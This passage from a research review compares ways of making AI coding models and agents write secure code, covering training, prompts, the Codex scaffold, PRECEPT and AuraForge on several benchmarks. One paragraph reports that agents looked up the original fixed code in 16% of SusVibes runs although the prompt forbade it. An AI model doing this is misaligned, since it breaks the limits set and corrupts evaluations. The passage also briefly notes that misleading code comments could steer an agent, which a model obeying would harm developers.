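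Le and colleagues also didn't run the repair loop on the models they had trained. The combined gain might be smaller than the sum of the two, because a model trained to write code that passes FALCON's probes would leave fewer flaws for the same attacker to find. They could measure the overlap by testing the 7B model before and after training, with and without the repair loop, on the same held-out tasks.

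## A side-by-side test of training, prompting and an agent

Other experiments, like FALCON's, leave open whether training or added steps work better. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that papers on secure code use such different datasets and analyzers that nobody can compare the gains they report. Patir and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison by testing trained models, prompts and a coding agent on the same two benchmarks, CWEval and BaxBench.

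The researchers tested an open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, without further training, after SafeCoder's fine-tuning on vulnerable and repaired programs, and after PurpCode's reinforcement learning. They also tested a small closed coding model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, both alone and inside the company's coding agent, Codex. The Codex scaffold, the software around the model, lets it edit files, use a command line and run the code it writes. The researchers also tried two security prompts on both models.

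The test has three layers: a model's knowledge of secure coding principles, whether its programs work and resist attack, and whether those programs are consistent with that knowledge.

### A quiz on secure coding

A secure coding principle states what a programmer should do, such as using parameterized queries, whereas a CWE names a mistake. Patir and colleagues collected 456 such principles from OWASP and CERT catalogs and had a language model turn them into questions with fixed answers. The questions cover what a principle means, why breaking it creates a vulnerability, how to follow it and when it applies. For example, one question is whether unsanitized input or missing authorization is the cause when a server returns another user's profile without checking permissions.

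Untrained Qwen, its two trained versions and the GPT model averaged 94% to 97% on OWASP's rules, which mostly concern web applications, and 86% to 91% on CERT's rules for C and C++. On both the C and C++ rules, every system did worst on the questions about why a violation is dangerous. SafeCoder's scores stayed within a percentage point of untrained Qwen's, and PurpCode's were slightly lower, so neither kind of training improved knowledge of the rules.

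The quiz is too easy to distinguish good models from one another. When Patir and colleagues checked 100 questions by hand, the official answer was correct for 93, so even a perfect model might score only about 93%. In a larger comparison of ten models, nine averaged between 88% and 92%, but their secure-pass rates on BaxBench ranged from 0.5% to 34.9%. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored half a point below untrained Qwen on the quiz but wrote more than seven times as many working, secure back ends.

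### What the models wrote

Each model wrote one program per task:

| Model | Method | CWEval pass rate | CWEval secure-pass rate | BaxBench pass rate | BaxBench secure-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Untrained | 68.9% | 41.2% | 12.8% | 3.8% |
| | Security prompt | 68.1% | 42.9% | 12.2% | 5.1% |
| | Self-criticism | 48.7% | 37.0% | 13.5% | 7.4% |
| | SafeCoder | 65.5% | 40.3% | 17.1% | 8.4% |
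| | PurpCode | 51.3% | 30.3% | 9.9% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Alone | 84.9% | 60.5% | 52.6% | 34.2% |
| | Security prompt | 82.4% | 72.3% | 53.8% | 38.3% |
| | Self-criticism | 59.7% | 57.1% | 38.5% | 30.6% |
| | Codex scaffold | 96.6% | 91.6% | 58.2% | 41.8% |

SafeCoder hardly changed Qwen's results on CWEval, but on BaxBench it raised the number of working, secure programs from 15 to 33 out of 392. (An appendix gives SafeCoder's BaxBench rate as 4.8%, but the published pass rate and secure share imply 8.4%, so the appendix probably has the digits swapped.)

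SafeCoder had done worse in other tests. Peng and colleagues, who drew 100 programs per task, found that it cut CodeLlama-7B's secure-pass rate on CWEval from 13.8% to 7.4%. Liu and colleagues had also seen a steep drop on CWEval's Python tasks with a 14B Qwen2.5 model, whereas Patir and colleagues measured only a small drop on Python, from 60% to 56%. The result evidently depends a lot on how each team does the training or the test.

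PurpCode scored lower than untrained Qwen on CWEval only because it wrote 21 fewer working programs. About 59% of the working programs were secure for both models. Patir and colleagues used the benchmarks' default settings, which leave out PurpCode's usual system prompt, and this may explain part of the drop.

The security prompt is a reminder to write secure code. With it, the GPT model wrote 14 more working, secure programs on CWEval, but Qwen wrote only two more.

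In self-criticism prompting, the model writes a program, looks for security problems in it and then rewrites it, without using any tools or tests. On CWEval, 68 of the GPT model's 71 working programs were secure with this method, but the model had written 101 working programs without it. In one task, the model replaced the required type of encryption with a more modern one, so the benchmark could no longer decrypt the result. In a task that asks for the output of `ls -l`, Qwen listed the directory with a library function instead, which prevents command injection but produces the wrong output. MACGEN also has a model review its own code, but it broke far fewer of GPT-4o's programs, possibly because its reviewer examines each function separately.

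On BaxBench, self-criticism raised the number of working, secure programs Qwen wrote from 15 to 29 without reducing the total number that worked. Training with SafeCoder produced four more working, secure programs than self-criticism did. For this model and benchmark, a prompt that anyone can add achieved most of the gain from training, although the developer has to pay for the extra review and rewriting each time.

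### The right principle and the wrong check

To find out why knowledge and code diverge, Patir and colleagues listed the principles that would stop each of 176 exploits. Many exploits have several possible defences, so each entry is a logical formula. For the user lookup, it might be

$$\text{parameterize} \;\lor\; (\text{accept only valid names} \land \text{escape special characters})$$

A program complies if it follows every principle in at least one of the alternatives. Two language models judged compliance for each working program, and a third call settled disagreements. Comparing their verdicts with the exploit tests gives four outcomes, shown here with examples from the paper:

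| | The exploit fails | The exploit succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Program complies** | SafeCoder passes a username and password to a database query as separate parameters | SafeCoder validates a web header's value but lets line breaks through |
| **Program doesn't comply** | The Codex agent checks that a file stays in the permitted directory, a defence missing from the formula | SafeCoder puts user input into a web page without escaping it |

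The header example shows how a model can follow a principle and still leave the program open to attack. A web server's reply starts with headers, one per line. If a visitor can put a line break into a header's value, whatever follows becomes a new header or part of the page. This attack is called header injection or HTTP response splitting. A value such as `en\r\nSet-Cookie: role=admin` would add a cookie the programmer never intended.

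The SafeCoder model accepted only certain types of header and checked the value too, but it checked whether the value could be encoded as UTF-8, the standard encoding for text. Line breaks are perfectly valid in UTF-8. In outline, the difference is:

```python
value.encode("utf-8")                # what the model checked

if "\r" in value or "\n" in value:   # what it needed to check
    raise ValueError("line break in header")
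```

"Validate all input" is the right principle here, but it doesn't tell the model that line breaks are the danger.

SafeCoder's training probably didn't cause this mistake. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested 32 models on these tasks, and for most of the models, nearly all the working programs were vulnerable to header injection. The models typically checked the header's type carefully but then used its value unchanged. GPT-5 secured more than half of its working programs against the attack, so current models can avoid the flaw. The researchers suggest adding header and log injection to training data like SafeCoder's.

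Across all the tests, 287 results were compliant but vulnerable, and 1,100 were secure but not compliant. Some of the 287 may have been misjudged, since the automated verdict matched a human's only about 82% of the time.

Patir and colleagues also measure the gap between knowledge and practice by subtracting the secure-pass rate from the quiz score. They report an average gap of 72.9 points on BaxBench and 47.9 on CWEval, though the scores in their own tables give about 39 for CWEval. The gap is also hard to interpret because many quiz questions have only two possible answers. A model can get about half of those right by guessing, but it can't write a working back end that way. Most of Qwen's gap on BaxBench also has little to do with security, since its secure-pass rate would have been only 12.8% even if every working program had been secure.

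A more informative experiment put the relevant principles for each task into the prompt. Averaged over both benchmarks, the secure share was 12.4 points higher than with the ordinary prompt, but the secure-pass rate was 1.1 points lower because fewer programs worked. SCGAgent's guidelines had also broken some programs. Telling a model which principles apply therefore helps with security, but the model may break the program when it tries to follow them.

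### Why the agent did better

The Codex scaffold produced the best results on both benchmarks. Patir and colleagues conclude that it helps by improving how the model builds software, since it adds no security knowledge. The scaffold gives the model access to the files and a command line, which lets it assemble a complete project, run it and fix what fails.

The extra working programs explain only part of the gain. On CWEval, the scaffold raised the number of working programs from 101 to 115, and the share of them that were secure from 71.3% to 94.8%. This added 37 working, secure programs, mostly because of the higher share. If the share had stayed at 71.3%, the scaffold would have added only about 10. On BaxBench, where building a working program is much harder, the extra working programs account for about 14 of the 30 additional secure ones.

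The agent never saw the results of the exploit tests, so it can't have simply fixed the failures they revealed. It may have tried unusual inputs itself, or just spent more time on each task. Patir and colleagues don't report what it ran or how many tokens it used. Codex's own instructions to the model could also have helped, since the security prompt alone added 14 working, secure programs on CWEval and 16 on BaxBench.

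Running the model alone was also an unusual way to use it. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* recommends GPT-5-Codex, an earlier model in the same line, only for agentic coding in Codex or similar environments. The scaffold's benefit also varies between models. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of general software work, the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5.4 did 4% better in Codex than with a plain command line, while GPT-5 did 25% better.

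The BaxBench result may understate the scaffold's effect. The agent scored zero on all 28 Ruby tasks, although the same model alone solved about nine of them. A fault in the setup seems more likely than an inability to write Ruby, especially because the evaluation counted missing programs as failures. Without the Ruby tasks, the secure-pass rate would be about 35% for the model alone and 45% with the scaffold.

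Coding agents still often fail to write working, secure code, despite the agent's 91.6% on CWEval. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) gave six frontier agents 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities, and the best agent succeeded on only 25% of the tasks.

### How to separate the effects

Patir and colleagues never ran the scaffold on Qwen or its trained versions. On CWEval, SafeCoder scored 40.3% and the agent scored 91.6%, but 19 points of that 51-point gap separate the two models before either gets any training or tools. The scaffold might help Qwen less, because Qwen may be too weak to use a command line well, or more, because Qwen has more broken programs to fix.

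With one program per task, chance can also reorder methods with similar scores. For a rate $p$ measured on $n$ tasks, the standard error from rerunning the model is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which is 4.5 points for a rate of 40% on CWEval's 119 tasks. The differences between untrained Qwen, the security prompt, SafeCoder and self-criticism are therefore too small to rank them on this benchmark. The scaffold's 31-point gain is much too large for chance to explain.

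The comparison also puts training at a disadvantage because it leaves out ProSec, LPO and the newer methods SecPI and SecCoderX, which had more encouraging results on CWEval.

An exact repeat of the test may no longer be possible. According to *The Codex Model Sunset* (Vaughan, 2026), OpenAI removed GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini from Codex's model menu in April 2026 and planned to shut down its older Codex models for developers in July. A new test should use an open-weight model anyway, because researchers could both train it and run it as an agent.

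Researchers could start with three versions of one model: the original, one fine-tuned with SecPI, and one fine-tuned on the same amount of ordinary code to show what any fine-tuning does. They would test each version alone, with a security prompt, with self-criticism and inside an agent. Generating ten programs per task would reduce the standard error on CWEval to at most 1.4 points.

Let $S_0$ be the untrained model's secure-pass rate when it works alone, $S_T$ the rate with security training, $S_A$ the rate with the agent and $S_{TA}$ the rate with both. The interaction between training and the agent is

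$$I = (S_{TA} - S_A) - (S_T - S_0)$$

Suppose the four rates are 50%, 60%, 80% and 84%. Training then adds 10 points to the model alone but only 4 inside the agent, so $I$ is −6. This means the two methods partly fix the same flaws. If $I$ were close to zero, their combined gain would be about the sum of their separate gains.

Finding out why the agent helps would take two more comparisons. In one, the model would work alone with the same token budget as the agent, which it could use to write several drafts. In the other, the agent could edit files but not run anything. Santos de Moura and colleagues plan a related study that varies the agent while keeping the model fixed. If training added almost nothing when the model ran inside the agent, a team that already uses an agent could skip the training.

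## Coding agents in real repositories: PRECEPT and AuraForge

CWEval tasks require a single function, and BaxBench tasks require a new application. Coding agents also add features to large existing projects, where security often depends on rules that aren't in the request.

Two methods from late 2026 try to teach agents lessons from security failures. *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) stores the lessons as written principles that an agent reads before it codes. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) stores them in a model's weights by fine-tuning the model on successful work in real repositories. PRECEPT worked well on single functions but didn't help in repositories. AuraForge's small model did improve in repositories, though from a very low starting point.

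### Flaws that functional tests miss

One SusVibes task is to write the function that checks passwords in the web framework Django. Some accounts have no usable password, and Django's secure version runs a slow dummy check for them so that every login attempt takes about the same time. Claude Sonnet 4's version returned immediately for these accounts. As Zhao and colleagues explain, an attacker could measure the difference in response time to find out which usernames exist, even though the function accepts correct passwords and rejects wrong ones.

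Another task comes from the Vyper compiler, where the secure code copies an array's data before storing its new length. Haynes (2026) points out in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* that swapping the two lines lets a program write outside the array, even though every functional test still passes.

In the original SusVibes tests of December 2025, the best agent was SWE-agent, an open agent program, with Claude Sonnet 4. It had a pass rate of 57% and a secure-pass rate of 11.8%. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest secure-pass rate, at only 12.9%.

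The prompts already included a general security reminder, and more specific hints helped little. Naming the CWE that each task targets raised Sonnet 4's secure-pass rate to 15.1%. Having the agent first pick likely CWEs from a list instead raised the secure-pass rate to 14.5% but cut the pass rate to 50.0%. The agent picked about seven CWEs per task and still often missed the right one.

Newer models do much better. Endor Labs, which sells security tools for coding agents, runs a leaderboard based on SusVibes. The rows up to April come from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, and the September rows from Haynes:

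| Agent and model | 2026 | Pass rate | Secure-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | February | 55.3% | 7.8% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | March | 63.1% | 21.8% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | April | 84.9% | 24.0% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | September | 82.1% | 34.1% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 87.2% | 37.4% |

*GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) gives Fable 5.1's secure-pass rate as 36.9%, a difference of one task. Fable 5.1's lead over Astra may be due to chance, since Endor Labs advises allowing for an error of 2 to 3 points in each score. The agent program matters more. Endor Labs reports that the earlier Fable 5 reached 29% in Cursor but only 19.6% in Claude Code.

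Even for Fable 5.1, 57% of the 156 working programs were insecure. Haynes estimates that the whole run cost $672, while having engineers review the working programs to find the 67 secure ones would cost about $7,800.

Agents can also cheat on these tasks, because the real fix is public. Danqing Wang and colleagues examined 5,174 SusVibes runs in which the agents had internet access and the project's history. The prompt forbade looking up the original code, but agents looked it up anyway in 16% of runs. Endor Labs gives no credit for confirmed cheating, which includes answers that a model recalled from training. Compagna counts 17 such cases for Fable 5.1 and none for Astra.

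Agents also have this difficulty in C and C++, not only in Python. *SecureVibeBench*, by Chen, Huang and colleagues, contains 105 C and C++ tasks from 41 projects, based on situations in which human programmers had introduced vulnerabilities. The best agent tested wrote correct and secure code for 23.8% of the tasks.

### Agents that repeat a flaw they have fixed

Guo and colleagues asked whether an agent that fixes a vulnerability avoids the same type of flaw later. They ran three agent programs, Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code, all with the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The tasks were single Python functions from the benchmark SeCodePLT, which groups variants of the same problem into families.

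The researchers built 14 sequences of tasks, each starting with a task on which all three agents had written working but insecure code. They showed each agent the failing security tests without naming the vulnerability, and the agents fixed the code in 85.7% of cases. After zero, three or six unrelated tasks, each agent received two more tasks with the same CWE as the first, one from the same family and one from a different family.

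In a new session, the agents introduced the same type of flaw in 26.7% of attempts. Agents that had never seen the earlier failure did so in 27.5%, so the fix had left almost no trace. The table shows the results when the later task came immediately after the fix:

| What the agent had | Flaw repeated, same family | Flaw repeated, other family |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier fix | 36.7% | 18.3% |
| A fix, then a new session | 35.6% | 21.7% |
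| The fix still in the conversation | 13.9% | 20.0% |
| A new session with the agent's own note | 13.9% | 13.9% |

The agents could evidently reuse a fix they could still see, but mainly on a close variant of the same problem. Although they had memory features, none recorded the fix without being asked. When Guo and colleagues asked them to, nearly half of the notes described the particular task's functions or fields instead of a general lesson.

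Published advice was too general. Giving the agents all 218 principles in an OWASP guide reduced the rate only to 24.2%, and giving them just the relevant ones reduced it to 23.3%. For a task that stores user data in a shared cache, the relevant principles included "Validate data length." Guo and colleagues rewrote this one for that class of code, telling the agent to limit both the number of entries and the size of each, and to keep storing data within those limits as before. Principles rewritten this way lowered the rate to 16.7%.

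### How PRECEPT revises its library

PRECEPT automates this rewriting. It starts with published principles, sorted into documents with an index that tells the agent when to open each one. A revised principle can also state when it applies, what the code must check, and what it must still allow. PRECEPT then repeats four steps:

1. **Test.** The agent attempts 507 training tasks with the current library.
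2. **Analyze.** The same Qwen model looks for the cause of each failure. The library may lack a principle, or the agent may not have opened the right document. A principle may also have missed the flaw or been so strict that the code rejected valid input.
3. **Draft.** The model revises principles for a class of code. A separate check rejects drafts that contain names or details from a training task.
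4. **Decide.** The agent runs the tasks again with the old and new libraries, and fixed statistical rules determine whether the change can stay.

One principle dealt with redirects, which send a visitor to another web address. The original version only stated the general rule, and the agent's code would redirect visitors to any address. A revised version added a check, but the check let through `//evil.com`, which browsers treat as a link to another site. PRECEPT classified this as a case of the principle missing the flaw and revised the check again.

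Step 4 needs fresh runs because an agent's results vary by chance. Tasks that failed partly through bad luck tend to go better next time, even if the new principle does nothing. In a calibration with an earlier version of the rules, PRECEPT accepted useless revisions 68% of the time when it reused the runs that had prompted them, but 12% of the time with fresh runs.

PRECEPT also keeps rejected revisions and can test them again. If round $r$ measures a gain $\hat\Delta_r$ with standard error $s_r$, the pooled gain and its standard error are

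$$\bar\Delta = \frac{\sum_r \hat\Delta_r/s_r^2}{\sum_r 1/s_r^2} \qquad\qquad s = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_r 1/s_r^2}}$$

More precise rounds therefore get more weight. If one round has a gain of 10 points with a standard error of 10, and another has a gain of 6 points with a standard error of 5, the pooled gain is 6.8 points with a standard error of 4.5.

PRECEPT can accept a revision if the secure share or the pass rate rises by more than half its standard error and the other doesn't clearly fall. This threshold is low, so some useless changes will get through. To keep small losses from accumulating unnoticed, PRECEPT also compares every new library with the agent that has no library, and rejects the new one if its pass rate is clearly more than three points lower.

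### Results on single functions

Guo and colleagues tested the final libraries on 129 SeCodePLT tasks from families that the agents had not seen in training:

| Agent | Library | Pass rate | Secure-pass rate | Secure share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | None | 51.3% | 41.7% | 81.3% |
| | Published principles | 50.7% | 42.5% | 83.8% |
| | PRECEPT | 51.4% | 50.6% | 98.5% |
| Claude Code | None | 46.3% | 36.9% | 79.7% |
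| | Published principles | 48.9% | 41.5% | 84.8% |
| | PRECEPT | 49.8% | 48.5% | 97.1% |
| Qwen Code | None | 45.0% | 36.9% | 81.9% |
| | Published principles | 47.6% | 40.7% | 85.5% |
| | PRECEPT | 48.9% | 47.8% | 97.8% |

The secure share rose without a loss of working code, which many of the training methods and repair loops did not achieve. On the same tasks and with the same model, three other methods that learn from an agent's experience reached a secure share of at most 87.7%.

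Almost 60% of Codex's overall improvement with PRECEPT came from ten tasks that test for one type of flaw, failing to limit how much memory or storage the code uses. Codex never wrote secure code for these tasks without PRECEPT, but did so in 68% of attempts with it. Every type of flaw (CWE) in the test also appeared in training, so the results show that the lessons transfer to new problems, but not whether they transfer to new types of flaw.

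The secure-pass rate for command injection fell from 69% to 46% because fewer programs worked, though all the working ones were still secure. Following a principle for another CWE, Codex filled in templates with Python's `str.format`. The templates in these tasks write a placeholder as `{{name}}`, which `str.format` treats as literal braces around the word, so a greeting came out as `Hello, {Alice}!`.

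With PRECEPT's library, the agents repeated a flaw in 11.5% of attempts on the later tasks, compared with 26.7% after a fix alone. The sequences used families held out from training, so the library contained nothing from the particular fix, and the improvement comes from general lessons about the same CWEs. Guo and colleagues achieved much of the same improvement with a simpler method, asking the agents to write their own notes, which gave a rate of 15.0%. These rates count a repeated flaw only when the program works.

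The library transferred well to another model. Principles learned with Qwen3.6 raised the secure share of Mistral Medium 3.5 from 81.9% to 97.3%. It transferred less reliably to other programming languages. On CWEval's JavaScript tasks, the Python-trained library lowered Qwen Code's pass rate from 86.7% to 60.0%.

### The cost of building and reading the library

Building each library took 35,600 to 46,400 agent runs. Each run used 310,000 to 390,000 input tokens, for a total of roughly 11 to 18 billion per library. At GPT-5.6-Luna's full price of $0.20 per million input tokens, that would cost about $2,200 to $3,600. Caching the input could reduce the cost by up to 90%, but it would still be more than SecPI's training cost of $100 or less.

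The agent also has to read the library for every task. It reads 110,000 to 160,000 input tokens per task without a library and 250,000 to 300,000 with the final one. At the same price, the extra reading costs at most about four cents per task, but it roughly doubles the input on short tasks.

### Why the library didn't help in repositories

Guo and colleagues also tried PRECEPT on SusVibes, using Codex with Qwen3.6. They trained on 88 tasks and tested on 48 from other projects, with three attempts each:

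| Library | Pass rate | Secure-pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4% | 6.9% |
| Published principles | 52.8% | 5.6% |
| PRECEPT, trained on SeCodePLT | 52.1% | 6.9% |
| PRECEPT, trained on SusVibes | 53.5% | 6.9% |

This was a single short run and could have missed a small benefit, but the failures suggest why general principles fell short. In one task from the template engine Jinja, Codex neutralized dangerous characters in the values of HTML attributes, as the relevant principle requires. But the vulnerability was in the attributes' names, where a space lets an attacker add another attribute, such as one that runs code when a visitor clicks.

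Lessons like this rarely apply to other tasks. On SusVibes, 98% of PRECEPT's security findings each applied to only one task, compared with 70% on SeCodePLT. Fixing one of the 88 training tasks raises the secure-pass rate by about one percentage point, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

The agent may also have needed to see the principles closer to when it edited the code. The median SusVibes run has 108 tool calls, such as opening a file or running a test, compared with 9 on SeCodePLT. Guo and colleagues examined 30 test tasks where the code worked but was insecure. Codex never opened the library's documents on 10 of them, and on most of the others it didn't return to them after it started editing. They plan to show the relevant principles at each edit, which would test this explanation. FALCON, which attacks the agent's code when the agent tries to submit it, did raise security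 scores on SusVibes by 3 to 5 points.

### AuraForge: security tests written from the attack

Training on repositories requires many tasks with reliable security tests. Many vulnerability fixes lack the programmer-written tests that SusVibes relies on. AuraForge generates tests, so it can use more of these fixes.

Like SusVibes, it removes the once-vulnerable feature and asks an agent to rebuild it. It also deletes the project's history and installed copies of the original code, so that a model in training can't copy the answer.

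Two agents then write the security tests. One reads public reports about the vulnerability, without access to the project, and describes what an attacker could achieve and how. The other turns this description into tests that try each attack and check whether it has any effect. AuraForge accepts the tests only if at least one fails on the vulnerable version and passes on the repaired one.

*markdownify*, a program that converts web pages to plain text with simple formatting marks, shows most clearly why tests should check a fix's effect. It turned an `<h3>` heading into a line starting with three `#` signs, so a page containing `<h2000000000>` made it try to write two billion of them. The original fix treated any heading level above six as six, and the programmers' test required exactly that. Four AI-written solutions instead treated such tags as ordinary text, which also stops the attack.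 The programmers' test rejected all four, but AuraForge's tests, which checked that the output stayed small, accepted them.

Danqing Wang and colleagues compared the programmers' tests with AuraForge's on 2,450 working solutions. The programmers' tests wrongly rejected 16.7% of the secure solutions, and AuraForge's rejected 2.8%. Both caught about 98% of the vulnerable ones. These rates may be too favourable, because the researchers accepted the verdict whenever both sets of tests agreed, as they did for 93% of solutions. A vulnerable solution that passed both would be counted as secure.

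Overly strict tests can't explain most of the insecure code on SusVibes. If tests wrongly rejected a sixth of secure solutions, a true secure-pass rate of 24% would be measured as 20%. Zhao and colleagues also revised such tests by hand, and Endor Labs excludes the strictest tasks.

### Training on successful runs

The resulting collection, AuraGym, has 679 tasks from 344 projects in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, covering 177 CWEs. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash attempted the tasks in a simple agent program, mini-swe-agent. Danqing Wang and colleagues kept 594 runs, covering 300 tasks, in which the code passed both the functional and security tests. They fine-tuned the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B on these runs. They used no reinforcement learning, though they suggest the tests could serve as rewards.

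In 108 of the 594 runs, DeepSeek received a hint describing the vulnerability. The researchers removed the hints before training, so the small model learned to produce secure code from the plain request, much as SecPI's models did.

They tested the model on SusVibes and on 82 new JavaScript and TypeScript tasks. They also trained a version on runs selected with the programmers' tests:

| Model | SusVibes pass rate | SusVibes secure-pass rate | New tasks, pass rate | New tasks, secure-pass rate |
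|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 12.9% | 2.1% | 12.2% | 0% |
| Trained with programmers' tests | 22.0% | 4.8% | 32.9% | 6.1% |
| Trained with AuraForge's tests | 28.0% | 5.9% | 36.6% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, not trained on AuraGym | 84.4% | 21.5% | 92.7% | 18.3% |

On SusVibes, training raised the number of working programs from 24 to 52 and the number that were also secure from 4 to 11. If the share of working programs that were secure had stayed the same, almost 9 would have been secure after training, so much of the gain comes from better general skill at repository work. The new tasks offer stronger evidence about security, because none of the original model's 10 working programs were secure, compared with 7 of 30 after training. The paper doesn't include a comparison with a model trained on runs that passed only functional tests, which would separate the two effects.

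The advantage of AuraForge's tests over the programmers' tests is also uncertain, because it amounts to two more working, secure programs on each benchmark. AuraForge's tests cover more tasks, so the difference could come from more training data rather than better tests.

The gains carried over to JavaScript and TypeScript projects that the model had not trained on. The paper doesn't appear to describe keeping the Python test projects out of training in the same way, even though SusVibes and AuraGym both draw on MoreFixes, a collection of fixes. The researchers built both sets of test tasks in much the same way as the training tasks and report no results on BaxBench, CWEval or SecureVibeBench.

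### Lessons in text or in weights

These results can't rank the two methods, because they used different models and mostly different tasks. On SusVibes, AuraForge improved a weak model, while PRECEPT left a stronger one unchanged. A small model has more to gain from learning from a better model's work, and PRECEPT by design used no model stronger than the one it was meant to improve.

A library of written principles is easier to correct than a trained model. A developer who found Codex printing `{Alice}` could trace the mistake to one principle and add an exception for templates with double braces. To fix the insecure password hashing that a model learned from SafeCoder's training, a developer would have to find the harmful examples and train the model again. The library can also be used with closed models and, as the Mistral result shows, moved to a new model. AuraForge's recorded runs can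 be reused too, but each new model needs its own training.

However, an agent can ignore text or never open it. Guo and colleagues also warn that an attacker could mislead the agent, for example by claiming in a code comment that another part of the program already checks an address. A model trained to write secure code doesn't need to look anything up or read an added library, though a misleading comment might fool it too.

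Developers could also combine the methods. They could run an agent with PRECEPT's library, keep the runs that produce working, secure code, and fine-tune the model on those runs with the library removed from them, as AuraForge did with its hints. If the trained model kept most of the gain, the agent would no longer need to read the principles, but people could still consult them to see what the training was meant to teach.

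AuraGym could also help test whether PRECEPT can learn a project's own rules. Guo and colleagues want to train PRECEPT on a project's earlier tasks and test it on later ones, but SusVibes has fewer than two tasks per project. AuraGym has 112 tasks from a single project, OpenClaw.
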